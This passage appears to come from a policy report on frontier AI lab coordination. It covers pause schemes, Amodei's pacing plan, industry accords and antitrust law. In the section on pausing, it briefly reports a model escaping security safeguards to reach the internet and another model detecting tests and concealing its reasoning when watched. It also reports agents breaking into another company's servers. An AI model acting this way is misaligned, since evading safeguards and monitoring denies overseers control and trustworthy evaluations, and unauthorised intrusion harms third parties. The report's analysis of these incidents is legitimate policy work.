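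In the race model, a follower that reliably dropped out would let the leader take full precautions. But the leader would have to believe the promise, and the Charter's wording leaves OpenAI a lot of freedom. The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide whether the rival had good values, whether it was careful enough and how close it was to AGI, and OpenAI's whole business would depend on the answers.

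Anthropic might already meet the two-year condition. One of its co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human help as early as 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. But OpenAI could reply that its own models are about as good, and the clause applies only to a project that gets close before OpenAI does. So the promise doesn't require OpenAI to stop in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind.

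OpenAI also did not explain what assisting a rival would involve. It would at least have to end its own frontier training. It might then lend the rival its processors and researchers, or hand over its safety methods and the weights of its best model. In 2018 OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with nothing to sell, so it would have given up much less than it would now, when investors have paid for those processors and expect a return.

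In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as evidence of good incentives, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns that the company abolished when it restructured in 2025. Also in 2025, OpenAI updated its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The clause applies to a careful rival, and the framework's provision to a careless one. OpenAI would have to decide which kind it was facing, and it would lose far less by deciding that the rival was careless.

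OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, no longer included the 2018 Charter's promise to assist a rival (Euronews, 2026). That month Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and argued for sharing the technology widely so that nobody had the ring. Putting OpenAI's resources behind a single leading project fits badly with that view. The Charter was still on the company's website in June with the clause intact, so it is unclear whether the promise still stands. It was never a contract with a particular rival, and a lab that wanted OpenAI's help would have little chance of enforcing it.

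### The merger approach of November 2023

Rival frontier labs are known to have discussed a merger only once. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Over the next few days, directors approached Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. Reuters reported at the time that he declined both proposals.

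Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member at the time of the merger discussions, gave a fuller account in a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that directors had held a call with Anthropic's leaders and that he had opposed a merger, while other directors were more favourable. The idea went no further because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever did not know which side had made contact first.

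He did not list the obstacles, but some are easy to guess. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had just agreed to invest in Anthropic. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees also threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Anthropic might therefore have merged with a company that had lost most of its staff. Altman returned within five days.

The stop-and-assist clause would not have required this merger, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of Anthropic's models. The directors were looking for a new chief executive in the middle of a crisis, so the episode is weak evidence about what would happen if two labs planned a merger calmly, with their investors' agreement.

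### Pausing when a model fails a test

Labs that will not merge or step aside might still agree to pause for a while. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
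3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work of their own.
4. Developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose a lab finds that its new model can guide untrained volunteers through most of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus. The lab stops training the model and tells its competitors what kind of ability it found and how large the model is. A second lab, which is training a larger model on similar data, pauses that run but continues its work on speech recognition. The first lab removes hazardous material from its training data, adds a filter and repeats the test. When the volunteers do no better with the model than with a search engine, both labs resume training.

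The third step is the main difference from a lab's own safety policy. A lab loses less by admitting a problem if its competitors have to stop too. The same rule may tempt a trailing lab to call for a pause, since a pause would hurt the leader more, and it gives the leader a reason to prefer easy tests.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in what makes a lab pause.

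| Version | Why a lab would pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public would criticise it for carrying on | A lab can ignore criticism, especially if few people know about the failed test |
| Agreement between labs | It has promised the other labs that it will pause under certain conditions | The labs have to trust each other and stay within competition law |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several labs' models, and all have agreed to pause if any model fails | Everyone depends on one auditor's tests, and a lab can refuse to join |
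| Legal requirement | The law makes it run the tests and pause if it finds a dangerous capability | Governments must pass and enforce the law, and it doesn't bind labs abroad |

METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which might make it a natural shared auditor, but neither company has announced that it would pause because of something METR found at the other.

OpenAI carried out the first two steps alone in September 2026. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Training of GPT-6 Astra stopped for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and the company's largest planned training run reportedly stayed on hold for longer. No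 other lab was obliged to join in. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

The decision to resume was harder to justify than the decision to pause. 80,000 Hours reports that the evaluators found Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The evaluators told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A shared pause would need a rule for when test results are unclear. If labs could resume in that case, pauses would be short for any model that could recognise tests.

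### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. Signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

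Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that labs had to improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July. He feared that more capable agents could do the same on a catastrophic scale.

He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He did not want to halt training. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the models of that time. Researchers can learn from current models what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He believes that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs use the time for safety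 research.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier lab takes in embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, including an antitrust waiver.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

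In *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, Singh (2026) reports that Amodei suggested the international talks might include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

Amodei followed this on 30 November with a second essay, which outlined a possible American law. He based it on five principles, which were that labs should assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, host embedded evaluators, keep AI from improving itself too quickly, and increase capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), labs would have to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could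 ban the release of one that was too dangerous.

Under the speed limit, a lab that trained a new frontier model would have to wait before using it for research on more capable successors. The wait would delay each round of self-improvement and give people time to examine the new model before it helped build the next one.

Anthropic is trying a short slowdown by itself. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The company may lengthen this period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

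In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, argues that a 14-day wait is too short. He had earlier compared the plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 km/h instead of stopping, but he now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude to reach the level he worries about. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. To add even one year, each wait would have to last about two months. The real delay would also be shorter than the total of the waits, because a lab could continue its research with the previous model during each one.

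Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next flagship model from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted a higher standard of safety and security before starting. Dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are joining them. Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, which makes their weights harder to steal. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

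The delay is a sacrifice for a company that had gone public only 11 days earlier. But smaller-scale research continues, and UA.News notes that this will make up for some of the lost time. Nobody outside Anthropic can hold it to the new date or decide whether it has met its own standard.

### Endorsements and commitments

Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed "variations" of the September plan within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*), but a lab could support any of these variations without agreeing to limit its own training.

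Altman made the most specific commitment. He agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. The next day he added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it began. He also wrote that pacing is not the same as stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposals. They wanted to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Labs would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI favours basing these thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI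 would make the first threshold depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models.

Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that a lab can measure during pretraining. But it depends on the test text and on how each model divides that text into pieces, so labs would have to agree on a common method. A limit on perplexity alone would also miss the great deal of skill that a model can gain in post-training without predicting ordinary text any better. OpenAI promised to publish its own progress on the measure but did not name a number at which it would stop.

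Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared Amodei's proposal for rivals to test each other's models. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and connected it to his own plan for a standards body, which could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors and wanted mechanisms to make this "more than just talk". He also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster and keep a handful of companies from controlling it. None of the three announced a limit on his own company's training.

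According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while asking the country to cooperate on safety. The American and Chinese governments have at least taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay.

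Several critics accepted that AI was dangerous but did not want its developers to decide how fast it advanced. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to the leading labs writing everyone else's rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

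The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that the plan would protect Anthropic from new competitors, which could not afford the same compliance costs. It also questioned the independence of METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies. Part of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela.

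Amodei does not defend company control as a lasting arrangement. In September he wrote that regulating all American frontier labs would be the most effective way to pace them, because it would cover those that refused to cooperate. In November he added that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. This answers part of Karpf's objection. It helps small developers less, since they would have to obey rules that the largest labs had helped design.

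Others think such a law would be too weak. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the proposed risk reports but suspects that a determined company could game any requirement. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That reason would disappear if every relevant country joined, so thezvi also asks Amodei to say whether he would support a pause in that case.

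### What the companies signed

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It was the first agreement after the September essay, and it did not limit the pace of development. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI in general. Nadella, Jeff Bezos and the head of AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

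The one-page Accord sets out four layers of control for each company. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for skills that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent board committee receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not name a common auditor or testing method.

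On 3 December the White House added deadlines, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six companies are to set up their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The Accord could still slow a lab indirectly if an auditor found a serious fault and the board committee held back a model until engineers fixed it.

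Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts resemble the third step of coordinated pausing, except that labs that receive them don't have to pause. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

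| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Governments | United States | Six, including France and Canada |
| Main duties | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Outside testing where appropriate and shared alerts about serious incidents |
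| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 for teams and auditors, 31 January 2027 for minimum standards | None |
| Limit on the pace of development | None | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents, but neither document is a pacing agreement, in which several labs commit to limit how fast they make their models more capable. Three weeks after the Paris Call, when Anthropic announced its delay and its 14-day wait, the other signatories were free to keep training at full speed.

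## What competition law lets rivals do together

Antitrust law, called competition law outside the United States, is an obstacle for labs that want to promise each other more than the White House Accord requires. It forbids competitors to agree to restrain competition, and a joint slowdown looks much like such an agreement. It also affects milder forms of cooperation, because lawyers can't always tell in advance which ones a court would accept.

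### The two tests

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, since a company that sells a chip to one customer can't sell that same chip to another. The Supreme Court has therefore read the rule as banning only unreasonable restraints. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the two main tests courts use to decide what is unreasonable.

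Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against the harm it does. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, or in themselves, usually including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Companies can't defend these agreements by explaining their motives. If two labs agreed to charge at least $30 a month so that both could afford safety research, a court would probably not consider how much research the money had paid for.

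Both tests apply only if there is an agreement. A lab that decides on its own to delay a model doesn't break section 1, even if its rivals respond by delaying theirs. But an informal understanding can count as an agreement, even without a signed contract.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the law, and the Justice Department can bring criminal cases. State attorneys general can also sue. So can customers and competitors, who bring most of the cases. A private plaintiff who wins receives three times the damage suffered, so an agreement that cost customers $100 million could cost the companies $300 million.

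Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies may argue that their agreement makes competition work better, for example by giving customers a product they would otherwise be afraid to buy, but not that competition itself is dangerous.

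A better precedent for the labs is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), about a limit on televised college football games. The Supreme Court would normally have condemned such a limit on output without further inquiry, but it applied the rule of reason because sports teams can't offer a competition at all unless they agree on some rules. The labs could argue that advanced AI also needs common rules before anyone can sell it safely. However, the NCAA lost even under the rule of reason.

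### Four kinds of cooperation

Sharing a vulnerability carries the least legal risk. If Anthropic finds a way past its model's safeguards and warns OpenAI, both can repair their models, and neither has agreed to sell less or charge more. In 2014 a joint statement on cybersecurity by the Justice Department and the FTC gave companies some reassurance about such warnings. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, the agencies thought properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant information such as the signatures of known attacks, not prices, output or business plans.

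In 2015 Congress added a temporary antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats, which it later extended for months at a time. Officials wrote their earlier statement, and Congress the exemption, with computer networks in mind, so both fit a report of a flaw in a lab's software better than a warning that a model can help design a biological virus. A lab sharing that warning might have to rely on the ordinary rule of reason, under which it would still have a strong case.

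Even work on vulnerabilities can raise objections if it shuts other companies out. In April 2026 an article in ProMarket, a competition policy publication at the University of Chicago, argued that Anthropic's Project Glasswing might break section 1. According to the summary of the objection in AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, members share sensitive technical information and get to use Claude Mythos Preview, which outsiders can't buy, and AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify such restrictions. A software company outside the project could therefore lose business to members that repair their products sooner, just as chip makers outside SEMATECH had to wait for new machines.

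A company can usually choose its own customers, so a plaintiff could not win in court just by showing that Anthropic was selective. The plaintiff would have to show that the members had agreed to keep others out, or that their exchanges had weakened competition between them. Anthropic also admitted Google, a direct competitor. The objection would be stronger if members kept their exclusive access long after they had made the urgent repairs.

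Cross-testing is somewhat riskier than sharing a vulnerability, especially if it covers unreleased models, because the tester may learn what a competitor is about to sell and when. Felstead warns that exchanging release dates or pricing plans can soften competition even without a formal agreement. If Google learned that OpenAI's next model was six months away, it could delay its own with less fear of losing customers. A lab could reduce this risk by keeping its testers apart from the staff who plan products.

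A court would probably judge cross-testing under the rule of reason, as long as each lab decided for itself when to release its models. If a lab promised to hold a model back until its rival was satisfied, the arrangement would start to resemble an agreement on output.

A US law specifically covers joint research ventures, such as a company set up by three labs to study how to detect deception in AI models. Congress passed it as the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, two years after American companies founded the research consortium MCC, and extended it to joint production in 1993. Supporters of the original act had argued that the threat of antitrust lawsuits was holding back American technology. Now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, it covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information.

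Under the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a contract for joint research by the rule of reason. If the partners also notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual damages instead of three times that amount. The partners may also recover their legal fees if they win. The act does not make them immune from antitrust liability.

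The act doesn't protect partners who divide up markets, exchange prices or sales figures that the research doesn't require, or restrict what any of them may sell. The three labs could therefore develop and publish a test for deception together, but the act wouldn't protect a promise that none of them would sell a model that failed it.

In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to organisations that write technical standards, provided they are open to interested parties, balance those parties' interests and allow appeals. The protection covers the organisation itself, not the companies that take part in it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning a standards body, which would probably not qualify if the three labs ran it for themselves. They therefore have a legal reason, as well as a political one, to let smaller companies in.

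An agreement to cap training compute carries the greatest risk of the four. Suppose the leading labs agree that for a year none of them will use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output, and that the companies' wording would matter. A promise to slow down together looks much worse than a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

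The labs could answer that computing is an input. Under a cap, they could still sell as many subscriptions as customers wanted, and they would compete to get better results from the same computing. Customers could reply that they pay for improvement and would get it later. The labs might also ask for the rule of reason because courts have no experience with such agreements. The Supreme Court has accepted such inexperience as a reason for caution. The labs would then have to explain how their argument differs from the one the engineers made in 1978.

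Felstead (2026) suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might be more sympathetic to labs that agreed to pause than it was to the engineers, because the risks from frontier AI could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't customers of any lab. But a pause works best when labs commit firmly, notify each other, check compliance and penalise cheating, and these features would help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

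The legal risk of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme therefore depends on the version. A lab that pauses voluntarily under public pressure runs little risk, but labs that sign a contract with each other to pause run a considerable one. A shared auditor with fixed, objective tests would be easier to defend than a contract, although one lab failing a test would still stop another lab's work. Labs would not violate antitrust law by pausing if the law required them to.

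OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause raises a similar problem. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but it would presumably need a rival's consent to assist it, and the two companies would then have an agreement that removed one of them from the market.

### Guidance from the agencies

From 2000 to 2024, companies could consult guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC on such questions. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not normally challenge. One zone covered partners whose combined share of each affected market was 20 per cent or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Neither covered agreements that were illegal in themselves.

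The guidelines would have given the frontier labs only limited help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would almost certainly hold more than 20 per cent of any market for frontier models. Two of them might have used the research zone for a joint safety project, but only if three other organisations were able and willing to do similar work. An agreement to cap computing would have remained as risky as before.

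The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, later said they had done so "entirely out of spite and resentment". In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. According to AI Central, comments closed in May, and one research group proposed a safety zone for joint research with a market share of up to 25 per cent.

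Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted to give businesses clearer guidance on collaborations, Eichelberger reported in March 2026 (*US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). In April he warned AI companies about unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in *The Prompt* (2026) what the new version should cover. The agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement since.

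A company with a definite plan can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. After studying the plan, the department may say that it does not currently intend to sue, decline to state its intentions, or say that it will sue. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Felstead suggests that labs may avoid the procedure because they fear the department will decline to state its intentions, and they will have drawn officials' attention to the plan without learning whether it would lead to a lawsuit.

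### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei described some of the coordination in his September plan as "legally challenging". CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reported that he wanted the government to mediate talks between labs or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver. The two positions are compatible, because Amodei's plan also included limiting the pace of development, and companies can discuss safety standards without agreeing to do that.

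Ferguson responded on 15 September, giving what he called his personal opinion. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would protect the leading companies from new competitors. An exemption might then let them compete less with each other too.

Two former officials also opposed a special exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws covered dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division in the same period, thought AI companies could make safe products without coordinating. He added that legitimate safety work needed no exemption because antitrust law did not prohibit it.

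Stanley Woodward, who oversees the antitrust division, was more welcoming. On 17 September he said that the government might update its cybersecurity guidance to deal with AI, and that any frontier lab that wanted a meeting would get one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that no lab had asked. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. They may have done so after Woodward spoke, or gone to other officials. A broad exemption would go much further than the narrow waiver Amodei had publicly requested.

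People in this debate use terms such as "waiver", "safe harbour" and "guidance" loosely, but these protections differ in who can still sue.

| Protection | What the labs would get | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines or a policy statement | An explanation of how the agencies would judge a type of cooperation | States, private plaintiffs, and the agencies if they changed their minds |
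| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current intentions towards one plan | The same |
| Notified research venture | The rule of reason and no triple damages | Anyone, but private plaintiffs would have less to gain |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Freedom from federal antitrust law for defined activities | Nobody under federal antitrust law, if the labs stayed within the exemption |
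| Law that requires a pause | A duty to stop, with no need for an agreement | Nobody under antitrust law, if the labs did only what the law required |

An agency can't create a new antitrust exemption by itself, so Amodei might need Congress to grant a waiver that protects labs from private lawsuits. Felstead mentions a possible alternative in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. A company that follows such an agreement may have a defence against antitrust claims.

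Felstead also suggests that Congress could amend the 1984 research act to allow pauses with a specific safety trigger, a time limit and a review process. Or it could copy the cybersecurity exemption, as the Law Reform Institute proposed in a draft bill. Companies could then exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Because Congress is slow, Felstead also recommends new guidelines with a safe harbour for joint safety research.

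The effect of any exemption would depend heavily on how Congress defined a risk. The leading labs could present almost any convenient delay as a safety measure if the definition were broad, but might have no protection against a new kind of danger if it were narrow. Felstead opposes a general exemption for this industry and wants conditions to stop labs from using safety as a cover for collusion.

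Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that antitrust agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that labs already have several ways to work together on safety, and more freedom to do so than the debate suggests.

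### European rules

The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of its founding treaty, also bans agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting technical development. It covers "concerted practices" too, in which companies coordinate without a full agreement. An agreement can be exempt if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

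Companies that do research together can avoid proving all this if they qualify for an exemption that the European Commission renewed in 2023. The Commission, quoted by Felstead, reasons that joint research is most likely to bring progress when partners contribute complementary skills or assets. All partners must have full access to the final results, and competitors may together have no more than 25 per cent of the relevant market. They lose the exemption if they fix prices, limit output or prevent each other from doing unrelated research.

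The American research act has no limit on market share, so the three largest labs could use it together. However, it offers less protection than the European exemption, which normally makes a venture lawful if it meets the conditions. Under the American act, a court can still find a qualifying venture unlawful under the rule of reason. Labs too large for the European exemption could still cooperate, but they would have to justify their agreement under the general conditions of Article 101.

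In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The three companies had been holding technical meetings, which are normal among carmakers. Their agreement held back an environmental improvement, whereas a cap on computing would be meant to reduce danger. But both involve competitors agreeing to improve their products less than they could, so officials may be slow to trust another industry that offers a good reason for doing so.

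In *AI & Antitrust* (Yale Journal of Law and Technology, 2021), Hua and Belfield compare proposals for cooperation between AI companies, including the windfall clause and OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, with competition law, especially the EU's. They find conflicts but think companies could reduce them by designing the cooperation carefully, for example by exchanging less commercially sensitive information. Felstead reaches a similar view of most American safety cooperation, but doubts that design can solve the problem for a pause, because a pause without firm commitments would be legally safer but less likely to work.

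### How much the law has prevented

Private lawsuits are a real threat. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok. The four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that each company may slow down alone, but argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

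The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because the other companies' leaders endorsed Amodei's plan without announcing a common limit. Harm will also be hard to prove. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which consumers claimed that Google's search agreements had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers would need similar evidence that they would otherwise have had better models.

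Even a weak case can be expensive to defend. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that a judge refused in November to separate SpaceXAI from the case. Lawyers at other labs have probably noticed that a public essay and a few supportive replies were enough to start the lawsuit.

Still, the law seems to have done little to stop labs from testing each other's models or exchanging warnings. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement and the tests by Anthropic and OpenAI both came in 2025, after the agencies withdrew their guidelines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then held talks on safety standards without a waiver.

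Legal uncertainty may have made labs more cautious about this cooperation. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what safety coordination the law allowed, and labs may have avoided testing unreleased models partly on legal advice. Outsiders can't know how many projects lawyers discouraged. But a lab that was determined to go further could have asked for a business review letter, and in September Woodward was still waiting for someone to request a meeting. Reports on the collapse of the 2026 cross-testing deal gave no legal reason for it.

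The law is a more serious obstacle to a binding agreement on pace. Labs that signed one would risk years of litigation and triple damages, which might deter them even if they all wanted an agreement. They have not all said publicly that they do. Any lab could lawfully adopt its own version of Anthropic's 14-day wait if it decided independently. But while the subscribers' lawsuit continues, the lab's lawyers might worry that the plaintiffs would present a matching wait as evidence of an agreement.

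## Commercial and organisational obstacles

Labs with legal permission to cooperate might still refuse, because many forms of cooperation would make them lose money or a competitive advantage. Much of a frontier lab's value lies in knowing how to train a good model. Its researchers know which data to use and in what proportions, how to reward a model during reinforcement learning, and which promising ideas have already failed. A lab that shares this knowledge with a competitor can't take it back, as it could with processors it had lent.

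### Why labs keep their methods secret

A company can patent a new training method or keep it as a trade secret. A patent gives up to 20 years of exclusive use, but the owner has to publish how the method works and would struggle to detect a competitor using it in a private training run. Labs therefore rely mostly on secrecy. Trade secret law lets them sue someone who takes a secret improperly, but not a competitor who discovers it independently. The protection ends once the method is public.

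Secrets are also hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. A lab that offered a rival a cheaper way to train models would have to reveal part of the method to show that it worked. A confidentiality agreement would help, but the lab could rarely prove that the rival's next improvement came from what it had been shown. Two labs that agreed to pool their methods would each be tempted to hold back the best ones.

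Labs used to publish much more. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, number of layers and mixture of training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all of these, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

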